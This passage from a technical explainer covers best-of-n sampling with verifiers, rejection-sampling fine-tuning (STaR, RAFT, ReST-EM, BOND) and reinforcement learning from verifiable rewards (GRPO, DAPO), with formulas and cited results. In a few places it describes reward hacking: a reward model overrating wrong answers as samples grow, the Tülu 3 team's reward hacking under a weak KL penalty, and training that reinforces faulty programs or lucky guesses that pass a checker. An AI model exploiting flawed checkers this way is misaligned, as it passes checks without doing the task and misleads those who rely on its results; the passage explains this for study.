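Adding samples from a second model has a similar problem, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Iyengar calculates that mixing samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would add five points on MATH if the two models failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

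### Graded scores as a race

When a verifier gives each sample a score instead of a pass/fail verdict, drawing more samples can make the result worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) attributes this to competition between the highest-scoring correct sample and the highest-scoring wrong one. If each sample is correct with probability p, about np of n samples are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong. The top score in each group rises as n grows, and the system returns a correct answer only if the top correct sample outscores the top wrong one.

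Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with their own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores from either group is then roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few samples, the group with the higher mean tends to have the highest score. The second term grows with n, so the group with the wider spread eventually has the highest score, even if its mean is lower. A large enough batch will contain a wrong answer that the scorer badly overrates.

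Comparing the means and the spreads gives four patterns:

| Side with higher mean | Side with wider spread | Success rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls towards zero |

Yano and colleagues call the third pattern reward hacking. To estimate where the wrong side catches up, they set the two top scores equal, μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n), with c for correct and w for wrong. Solving for n gives

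n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

One small reward model scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems. Correct answers had a mean score of 6.1 with a variance of 3.7, and wrong answers had a mean of 3.4 with a variance of 8.1. The standard deviations are 1.92 and 2.85, so n* is about 72. This result is so sensitive to the spreads that halving the gap between the standard deviations would raise n* to nearly 28 million. The formula also leaves out the pass rate, so n* is a rough crossover point and not the exact best number of samples.

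In simulations with normally distributed scores, all four patterns appeared as predicted, and n* was close to the best number of samples. For real data, Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to Brown and colleagues' published samples, which contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, their scores were also less spread out, which should eventually make the success rate fall.

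Averaged over all problems, however, the success rate was still rising slightly at 8,192 samples for the four reward models with detailed figures. Many of the predicted declines may occur only with more samples, or may not occur at all because real scores are not normally distributed. With one of the reward models, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for 41% of the sets of scores for correct answers and 9% of those for wrong answers. This affects the formula for n*, which assumes normal distributions, but not the broader account of a race.

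The ceiling described earlier applies again when scores have a maximum. The simplest example is a pass-or-fail checker. If a checker instead scores programs by the fraction of tests they pass, a large batch will usually contain some with full marks. Iyengar shows that, as the batch grows, the success rate approaches the share of full-mark answers that are correct.

### When to stop sampling

Yano and colleagues turned n* into a rule for stopping early. Correct samples aren't labelled during selection, so the rule fits two overlapping normal curves to all the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. From the 32nd sample onwards, the system stops if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of samples drawn. It then returns the highest-scoring answer.

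With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule reduced compute by 32% and raised the overall success rate from 34.3% to 35.0%. With three other reward models, it reduced compute by 21% to 28% and changed the success rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

The early-stopping rule helped most on problems where extra samples lowered accuracy. On those problems, the Allen Institute's reward model picked a correct answer 5.7% of the time with the full budget and 11.6% with early stopping. Drawing only 32 samples would have given 19.0%, so the rule often stopped too late. It can also stop too soon when wrong answers have a higher mean score but correct answers have a wider spread of scores, because accuracy would recover with more samples. This occurred in 1.4% of cases.

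With a pass-or-fail checker, the system can stop at the first sample that passes. If the checker is perfect, this takes an average of 3.6 samples instead of eight at p = 0.25, and about 19 instead of 64 at p = 0.05. However, it adds delay because the system has to draw samples one after another or in small batches.

Compute saved on easy problems can be used for more attempts on others. In simulations on CodeContests, Iyengar found that stopping at the first attempt that passed used 5% to 25% less compute, with about the same success rate. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average. But some problems are not worth further attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that outputs were longer on problems with lower pass rates, so concentrating on solvable problems saves tokens as well as attempts.

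### Cost and recent systems

Although best-of-n selection adds to the cost of every query, it can still be cheaper than using a stronger model. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Cost per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 3.6 cents | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 13 cents | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 17 cents | 26.7% |

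The comparison again lets the benchmark's tests choose DeepSeek's patch, and the cost advantage shrinks with more attempts. At the same price per attempt, the 250 attempts needed to solve 56% of issues would cost $1.80 per issue. Which model size is more efficient also depends on the task. With the same amount of computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more MATH problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

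By 2025, developers were applying best-of-n selection to coding agents, which work through a software issue in many steps. Each sample is a complete run that ends in a patch. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab points out that a large set of patches is useful only if the system can select a correct one. Iyengar describes two ways to do this. Some systems run the patches against tests written by a model. Others, such as R2E-Gym, can have a language model score the patches without running them.

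Iyengar's analysis of R2E-Gym's published runs shows that a checker can lower the solve rate when there are few samples. A single run solved 32.5% of issues in SWE-bench Verified. Rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the system threw away some correct patches and had no second attempt. Among fixed thresholds, a lenient one worked best with two runs and a stricter one with four or more. Returning the highest-scoring patch did better than any fixed threshold with two or more runs.

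Another 2025 system, Weaver, combines the scores of many weak checkers. On the 500 MATH problems, the answer Weaver scored highest was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, Weaver reached about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

Because the best choice varies, Iyengar proposes first testing on a small set of problems with known answers. The method uses this pilot to estimate pass rates and checker errors, then chooses the models, the number of samples and the amount of checking. On new problems, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best option in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

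## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) moves the extra sampling of best-of-n selection into training. One round has four steps:

1. Draw several samples for each training problem.
2. Run the checker and discard the failures.
3. Remove duplicates from the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on what remains, exactly as if people had written it.

Developers can then repeat the round with the new model. Lambert explains that the name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing samples from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discarding those that don't belong to the harder target distribution.

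On the second-largest-value task, two of the eight programs passed. If they differ only in their variable names, a strict filter keeps one of them. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of each token in whatever the filter keeps. The six failures are not used in training, so the program that sorts the list and takes the second item becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all programs must add up to one. With enough training on this one task, the model would write only the accepted programs, which is of little use. Developers instead train briefly on thousands of tasks and hope that the improvement carries over to new ones.

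### What the fine-tuning aims at

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) treats rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a case of expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a distribution and fitting a model to it.

Keeping only the samples that pass the check produces a distribution over the model's own correct answers, in the same relative proportions as before. Best-of-n selection approaches this distribution as n grows. Nobody can write the distribution out in full, but each accepted sample is a random draw from it.

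Fine-tuning then moves the model towards this target by reducing KL(target ‖ model), the average of ln(target probability / model probability) over answers drawn from the target. The target stays fixed during the round, so reducing this average requires raising the log-probability of accepted answers, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

With a pass-or-fail checker, the divergence puts a floor under the pass rate:

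p ≥ exp(−KL(target ‖ model)).

At p = 0.25, the divergence starts at ln 4, and the floor equals the current pass rate. If fine-tuning halves the divergence, the new pass rate is at least 0.5. In principle, then, a round cannot make the model worse on its training problems, in the sense that it cannot lower the average logarithm of their pass rates. In practice, developers fit the model to a few samples rather than the whole target, so this guarantee may not hold. It also does not extend to new problems.

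### From a board game to mathematics problems

The loop predates its use on language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow expert chose moves using a tree search that simulated 10,000 games per move, and a fast neural network learned to imitate it. The network then guided the next search. In one test, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the plain search, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The final program learned from scratch and defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Other researchers applied expert iteration to formal proofs.

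*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the tree search with the model's own written reasoning. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote one solution per problem, and the researchers kept the solutions whose final answers matched the key. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on these solutions, sampled again from the fine-tuned model, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

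For problems the model got wrong, they added a step called rationalization. They put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, collected reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, the full method reached 72.5%, compared with 68.8% without rationalization and 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone. GPT-3, about 30 times larger and also fine-tuned on the answers, scored 73.0%. Hints helped little on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They produced usable solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy was 10.7% with them and 10.1% without.

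The methods of 2023 drew many samples per problem. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) worked on conversation, so they used a learned reward model and trained on the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt. The average reward of a Llama-7B model rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The comparison was uneven because PPO kept several models in memory at once, which left the researchers enough memory to train only a small set of added parameters. RAFT handled one model at a time, so they could train all of its parameters.

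Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which they called RFT, on GSM8K. They fine-tuned Llama models on human-written solutions, then drew 100 solutions per question at temperature 0.7. They discarded any with a wrong answer or with arithmetic that failed a check in Python, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and added these to the human-written set. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and from 50.0% to 54.8% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but did not improve for the 33-billion-parameter Llama.

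Singh and colleagues ran several rounds of sampling and fine-tuning on Google's PaLM 2 models, a method they called ReST-EM. They drew 32 samples for each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. Test accuracy rose by about six percentage points on both. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%. Sampling again from an improved model helped a little more than drawing extra samples from the original. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score even as the training score kept rising, probably because the model overfit the small set of problems.

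Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each, and it reached higher accuracy when the solutions were its own than when people had written them. They suspect that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes.

| Method | Samples per problem | Samples kept | Model fine-tuned in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Every correct one | Original |
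| RAFT | 8 to 32 | The highest-scoring one | Latest |
| RFT (Yuan and colleagues) | 100 | One correct solution per list of equations | Original, one round |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Up to 10 correct ones | Original |

### Distilling best-of-n selection

Fine-tuning on the best answer in each batch is a way to distill best-of-n selection, so that one sample from the new model is as good as the best of n from the old one. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics for a learned reward model. Fine-tuning on the selected answers reduces KL(best-of-n ‖ model). This divergence is large if the model rarely writes something that selection would return, so reducing it favors broad coverage, though sometimes the model also keeps mediocre answers.

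The opposite divergence, KL(model ‖ best-of-n), is large if the model writes answers that selection would rarely return. Reducing it pushes the model towards a few strong answers and can destroy variety. Its gradient is a reinforcement learning update in which the reward depends on how an answer ranks among the old model's answers. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, an equal mix of the two objectives reduced both divergences. It also raised the rank of the model's answers about as much as minimizing this divergence alone, while plain fine-tuning raised it less.

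Best-of-n sampling takes a lot of compute when n is large, so Sessa and colleagues distill in small steps. The best of two samples from a best-of-two distribution is equivalent to the best of four from the original, and ten such steps would in theory match the best of 1,024. On the task with p = 0.25, perfect distillation of best-of-two would raise the pass rate to 0.44, 0.68 and then 0.90 over three steps. RFT with a pass-or-fail checker would bring p to 1 in one round if the fit were perfect, because it discards every failure, while best-of-two still returns a failure when both samples fail.

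### Which accepted samples to train on

Easy problems produce more accepted samples than hard ones. With 32 samples each, a problem with a pass rate of 0.75 yields about 24 accepted samples and a problem with a pass rate of 0.125 yields about four. If developers train on all of them, the easy problem gets six times the weight of the hard one, although the expectation-maximization target weights the two equally. ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem reduces the ratio to 2.5. Keeping one solution per problem makes the weights equal but shows the model only one way to solve each problem.

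Pooling answers across prompts can also leave some prompts out when the checker gives scores. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, choosing the best answer to each prompt uses all five prompts, but choosing the five highest scores overall takes two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Ranking a reward model's scores across prompts is doubtful anyway, because the model is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

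The number of samples worth drawing depends on how many are distinct. The 7-billion-parameter Llama wrote an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question in 100 attempts, but these contained only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. Yuan and colleagues found that training on all the correct solutions gave similar accuracy to training on only the distinct ones, but took much longer. The 33-billion-parameter model was correct 88.7 times in 100 but produced only 2.78 distinct lists, which they think is why it did not improve. Samples from four smaller models together contained 12.84 distinct lists per question. When trained on combined solutions from several models, the smallest Llama reached 49.3% accuracy, nearly eight points more than with its own solutions.

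### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

An answer matcher accepts lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer on 40% of five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It guesses correctly on another 12% of the questions, so 23% of the accepted solutions contain reasoning that does not support the answer. With yes-or-no questions, the share is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues list such questions as a limitation of STaR and leave open how to filter out the bad reasoning.

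Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using rationalization. The models got worse because more of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, and on addition problems the written working became nonsense. Yuan's and Singh's groups both sampled at 0.7 with good results, perhaps because their models were much stronger than GPT-J. Singh and colleagues left out rationalization after preliminary experiments in which its hints greatly increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but wrong reasoning.

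### Problems with no accepted sample

If every sample for a problem fails, the problem drops out of the training set. Singh and colleagues had correct solutions for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. When they trained GPT-J on addition without hints, it generally had to master numbers of one length before it made progress on the next length, whereas with hints it learned several lengths at once.

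PaLM 2-S improved more from training on the larger PaLM 2-L's solutions than from training on its own. Singh and colleagues attribute part of this difference to PaLM 2-L's solutions, which covered more questions.

The results of RFT can depend heavily on the model's starting accuracy. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 2-7B separate skills, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet and multiplying a letter's numerical code, then applied RFT to a small set of problems that combined two skills. On one combination, a version of the model that began at 16% accuracy rose to 72%, while another that began at 2% fell to zero. On a different combination, however, even a version that began at 2.3% rose to 29.7%.

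### Loss of variety

In theory, RFT should not reduce the variety of correct answers, because the target keeps them in their old proportions. Small batches can still reduce it by chance. The model from the previous section writes a clumsy correct program 20% of the time and a neat one 5% of the time, so eight samples contain no neat program about two-thirds of the time. Training on such a batch makes the clumsy style more common. On some other tasks, the neat style will be overrepresented by chance, so the losses partly cancel. But once a rare style has disappeared from the samples, further rounds have no examples from which to restore it.

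Measurements are more reassuring than this argument suggests. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k they tried, though usually most at k = 1. If training had only removed the model's less common solutions, pass@k should have fallen below the original model's at large k. In RAFT, the effect on diversity depended on the sampling temperature. The share of distinct two-word sequences in the model's answers fell from 0.250 to 0.230 after training on samples drawn at temperature 0.7, but rose to 0.263 with samples drawn at 1.0.

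### Between stages of reinforcement learning

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. Developers can apply it after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLVR. They typically draw 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Lambert's companion code also trains on randomly chosen samples as a control, to test whether selecting samples improves the results.

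DeepSeek-R1 set the pattern for using RFT after reinforcement learning: a model that has learned to reason by reinforcement writes the solutions for a further round of fine-tuning. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) follows it. The model interprets images and plans actions for robots. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, its developers drew four samples per query and applied three filters:

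- The final answer had to reach a set threshold on the reward used in the reinforcement learning.
- A language model scored the reasoning, and the developers rejected chains that were incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image.
- The developers favored queries on which the samples agreed, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

About a million examples remained. Samples agree more often on easy queries, so the third filter tilts the data towards what the model already does well.

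The developers considered the reinforcement-trained model's range of outputs too narrow to build on directly, so they went back to the pre-trained checkpoint and fine-tuned it on the million examples, together with other data that gave answers without reasoning. They report that one cycle was enough, and they followed it with a second stage of reinforcement learning. The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for the best model of similar size, but this comparison doesn't show how much restarting from the checkpoint contributed. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of restarting separately, with a smaller PaLM 2 model. Restarting from the base model in each round gave about the same score on APPS as continuing from the latest model, and a substantially better score on HumanEval, which was not part of the training.

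## Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) also learns from failed samples, by making them less likely, and it draws new samples every few updates.

### The policy gradient

RLVR trains the policy to raise its average reward. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and let r(y) be the reward, 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible answers. If the checker makes no mistakes, J is the pass rate p.

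Training needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases J fastest. The reward for a given answer does not depend on the parameters, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). There are far too many possible answers to compute this sum directly, but a standard identity makes it possible to estimate it from samples. The derivative of ln x is 1/x, so ∇ ln π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), which means that ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ ln π(y). Substituting this gives

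∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ ln π(y).

Every term is now weighted by π(y), so the sum is an average over answers drawn from the policy. Developers draw samples, multiply each sample's ∇ ln π(y) by its reward, and average the results. The formula doesn't use the reward's derivative, so any program that returns a number can serve as the checker.

Fine-tuning makes a text y more likely by moving the model's parameters in the direction ∇ ln π(y). If samples that pass get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, a single policy gradient step is therefore a fine-tuning step on the samples that passed. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* splits the update into this direction and a number that scores the result. The update makes the sample more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

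### Subtracting a baseline

Developers subtract a baseline b from every reward so that failures get negative numbers. This does not change the average update. The extra term is −b Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y), which equals −b Σ ∇π(y), or −b times the gradient of Σ π(y). The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient is zero.

A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. Suppose ∇ ln π(y) has the same average squared length, L, for passing and failing samples. Without a baseline, only passing samples contribute, and the average squared length of a contribution is pL. With a baseline, it is [p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²]L, which is smallest when b = p, where it equals p(1 − p)L. The average contribution is the same either way, so the whole reduction is in the variance. The average squared length falls by 25% at a pass rate of 0.25 and by 90% at a pass rate of 0.9. If passing and failing samples have gradients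 of different sizes, the best baseline is not exactly p, and a poor choice can increase the variance.

The reward minus the baseline is the simplest form of the advantage, which measures how much better a sample did than the policy's average.

### GRPO on eight samples

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a value model, a second neural network usually about as large as the policy. The value model has to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this is especially hard for reasoning models, which may later revise or contradict what they have written.

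Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, has no value model. It compares each sample with the others for the same prompt. On the second-largest-value task, one step works like this:

1. Draw eight programs and run the tests. Two pass and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0.
2. Compute the mean reward, 0.25.
3. Compute the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
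4. Subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

The advantages of the two successes (+1.73 each) and six failures (−0.58 each) sum to zero, apart from rounding. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes them in terms of the pass rate p, as √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger weight. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

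Every token in a sample receives the same advantage, because the checker scores only the finished program. In a failing program, the correct first line gets −0.58, just like the faulty line that sorts the list and takes the second item. Averaging over samples partly corrects this. If all eight programs are the same length and begin with the same line, the updates to that line's probability cancel exactly, because the advantages sum to zero. Only the parts that differ between passing and failing programs produce a net change. But a pointless or mistaken step in a passing sample becomes more likely, and undoing this can take many more samples.

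DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a small coding model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual value, but came close after tuning. GRPO's main benefits are that it saves memory and needs less tuning.

### Groups without contrast

If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group contributes nothing to the policy gradient, although developers have paid to generate and test it. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

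At a pass rate of 0.25, this happens to about 10% of groups of eight. At 0.05 or 0.95, it happens to about 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of 16. The problem grows as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that the share of prompts with only correct samples rises throughout a run, which leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch and makes the updates noisier.

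One remedy is to keep drawing prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. Another is to drop the uniform groups and accept a smaller batch. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that dropping them gave better final results than counting them in the average. They also permanently retired any prompt once its pass rate reached 0.9, since an easy prompt usually stays easy, and this improved results too.

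None of these remedies helps with problems the model never solves. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* with Q, a terse programming language used in finance that rarely appears in public code. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on Q code that solved none of the 136 test problems. After GRPO, 89.1% of its programs were valid Q, but only 5.0% solved the problem. They then added two solved examples to the start of half the training prompts, and reduced that share to zero by the end of training. The success rate on test prompts without examples rose to 26.3%.

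The reward in this experiment included partial credit for each test passed, so rewards can differ within a group even when it contains no full solution. When Agashe and colleagues paired the solved examples with a different policy gradient algorithm, accuracy rose on three of five puzzle tasks but fell on the other two, in one case from 8.7% to 1.7%.

### Reusing samples safely

The policy gradient formula assumes that samples are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current version of the model. Generating samples is slow, so developers usually make several updates with each batch. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 smaller batches and made one update with each. By the last update, the policy had already changed 15 times since it generated the answers.

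GRPO corrects for this with a probability ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. A ratio of 1.1 means the token is now 10% more likely. The objective multiplies each advantage by this ratio, so tokens that have become more likely count for more. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

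Large ratios make the estimate unreliable, so GRPO uses the clipping method from PPO. For each token with ratio ρ and advantage A, it maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A common value of ε is 0.2. With this value, if a token in a passing program had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it, increases beyond 0.36 don't improve the objective, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token in a failing program with the same starting probability stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.24. Clipping doesn't move the probability back, and updates for other tokens can still move it past the limit because all tokens depend on the same parameters.

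DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, so a token could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. DeepSeek found that a low limit removed the gradients for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high limit could make training unstable.

GRPO's objective, like the one in *Tülu 3*, includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the starting model. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Because the reference moves, the penalty limits how quickly the policy drifts but not how far it can go. *DAPO* drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from where it started. Khatri and colleagues also train without it. The penalty can still be useful. Mroueh notes that the Tülu 3 team saw reward hacking when they combined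 a weak penalty with rewards for satisfying constraints.

### What the variants repair

*DAPO* reports that plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached only 30% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. Five changes closed the gap, added one after another:

| Change | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
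| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| Replace groups without contrast | 50% |

Two of the changes concern long answers. A program that stops the model at a fixed length normally marks the unfinished answer as a failure, even if the reasoning so far is sound. One change removes this misleading penalty by ignoring unfinished answers. The other applies a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and increases up to a hard limit of 20,480, which discourages excessive length without sharply penalizing an answer for one extra token.

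The clipping change addresses a loss of variety in the model's samples. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping applies, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Training therefore favors what the model tends to write, and the samples for a prompt soon become nearly identical. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens down to zero.

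GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each answer and then over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. This weakens the penalty on each token of a long, repetitive wrong answer, and answers grow longer for no benefit. Averaging over all tokens at once fixes this bias by weighting every token equally.

The gains in the table depend on the order of the changes, so the eight-point gain from the last step does not prove that replacing uniform groups matters most. A language model also rewrote the training questions so that every answer was an integer, which helped to avoid checker errors. For example, if an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten question asked for a + b + c instead.

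Dr. GRPO, another 2025 variant, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The division multiplies the centered rewards by about 3 if one sample in eight passes, but by 2 if four do. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore get extra weight, which changes what GRPO maximizes across prompts. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and found that all three performed similarly.

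GSPO and CISPO change the probability ratio. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, just as the checker gives one verdict for the whole answer. CISPO keeps a ratio for each token and caps it. A token past the cap still contributes to the gradient at the capped weight, whereas ordinary clipping would drop it. In an early comparison by Khatri and colleagues, both reached a much higher final pass rate than DAPO's objective. But once they had made all their other improvements, switching back to DAPO's objective slowed training and left the final pass rate about the same. They still prefer CISPO because it is less sensitive to the choice of cap.

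### Why the pass rate rises

Mroueh proved that GRPO raises the pass rate under simplified conditions. The analysis omits clipping, keeps the KL penalty against a fixed reference model, and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for every prompt. Under that policy, the probability of each answer is its reference probability multiplied by e^(A/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where A is the advantage and β is the weight of the penalty.

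All accepted answers have the same advantage, and so do all rejected ones. The gap between the two is 1/σ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the rewards under the previous policy. The odds of success after a round are therefore

new odds = reference odds × e^(1/(βσ)).

The exponent is always positive, so the new odds always exceed the reference model's. If repeated rounds settle on a pass rate, it must therefore be higher than the reference model's. For example, with a reference pass rate of 0.25 and β = 1, the odds start at 1 to 3 and σ is 0.433. The first round multiplies the odds by about 10, which raises the pass rate to 0.77, and later rounds bring it to about 0.81. With the much smaller penalties that developers use in practice, the formula gives a pass rate close to 1 after one round.

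Real training falls well short of this because it takes small steps from a few samples and must use the same parameters for every prompt. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, for one pass through GSM8K's training problems and measured its success rate with 50 samples on each of the 1,319 test questions. The average rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate climbed quickly to 1 on some questions and oscillated on others. It hardly moved on questions where it started at zero, as the formula predicts, because zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero.

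The proof applies to any answer the checker accepts, right or wrong. If the sort-and-take-second program passes the tests, GRPO makes it more common too. In the idealized solution, accepted answers keep their relative proportions, as they do in the target for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. So if half of the accepted programs are faulty at the start, half are still faulty when every program passes.

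### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The early gains from RLVR in *Tülu 3* were small, and the models had already been extensively tuned. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, had no such tuning before RLVR raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 77.9%. A majority vote over its samples reached 86.7%.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 samples per question, for a total of about 5.3 million samples. The model's accuracy on the three easiest levels of MATH soon reached 90% to 95% and then stayed flat. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

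The answers also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words associated with checking work, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length rose sharply.

The starting model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this data helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. A rise in single-sample accuracy does not show whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones reliable.

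### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the pass rate depends on training compute. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, with 16 samples each. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches (not the advantage). C_mid is the compute at which a run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, a run has made 80% of that gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

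Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and extrapolated to 100,000, and the measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested an error of about 0.02 in the estimated ceiling.

Many popular design choices mainly affected how fast a run approached its performance ceiling, but some changed the ceiling. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate, and larger batches had a similar effect. A larger model surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. For a fixed total number of samples, using 8, 16, 24 or 32 samples per prompt made almost no difference. Some methods lead early but fall behind later, so comparing final scores from short runs can favor the wrong method.

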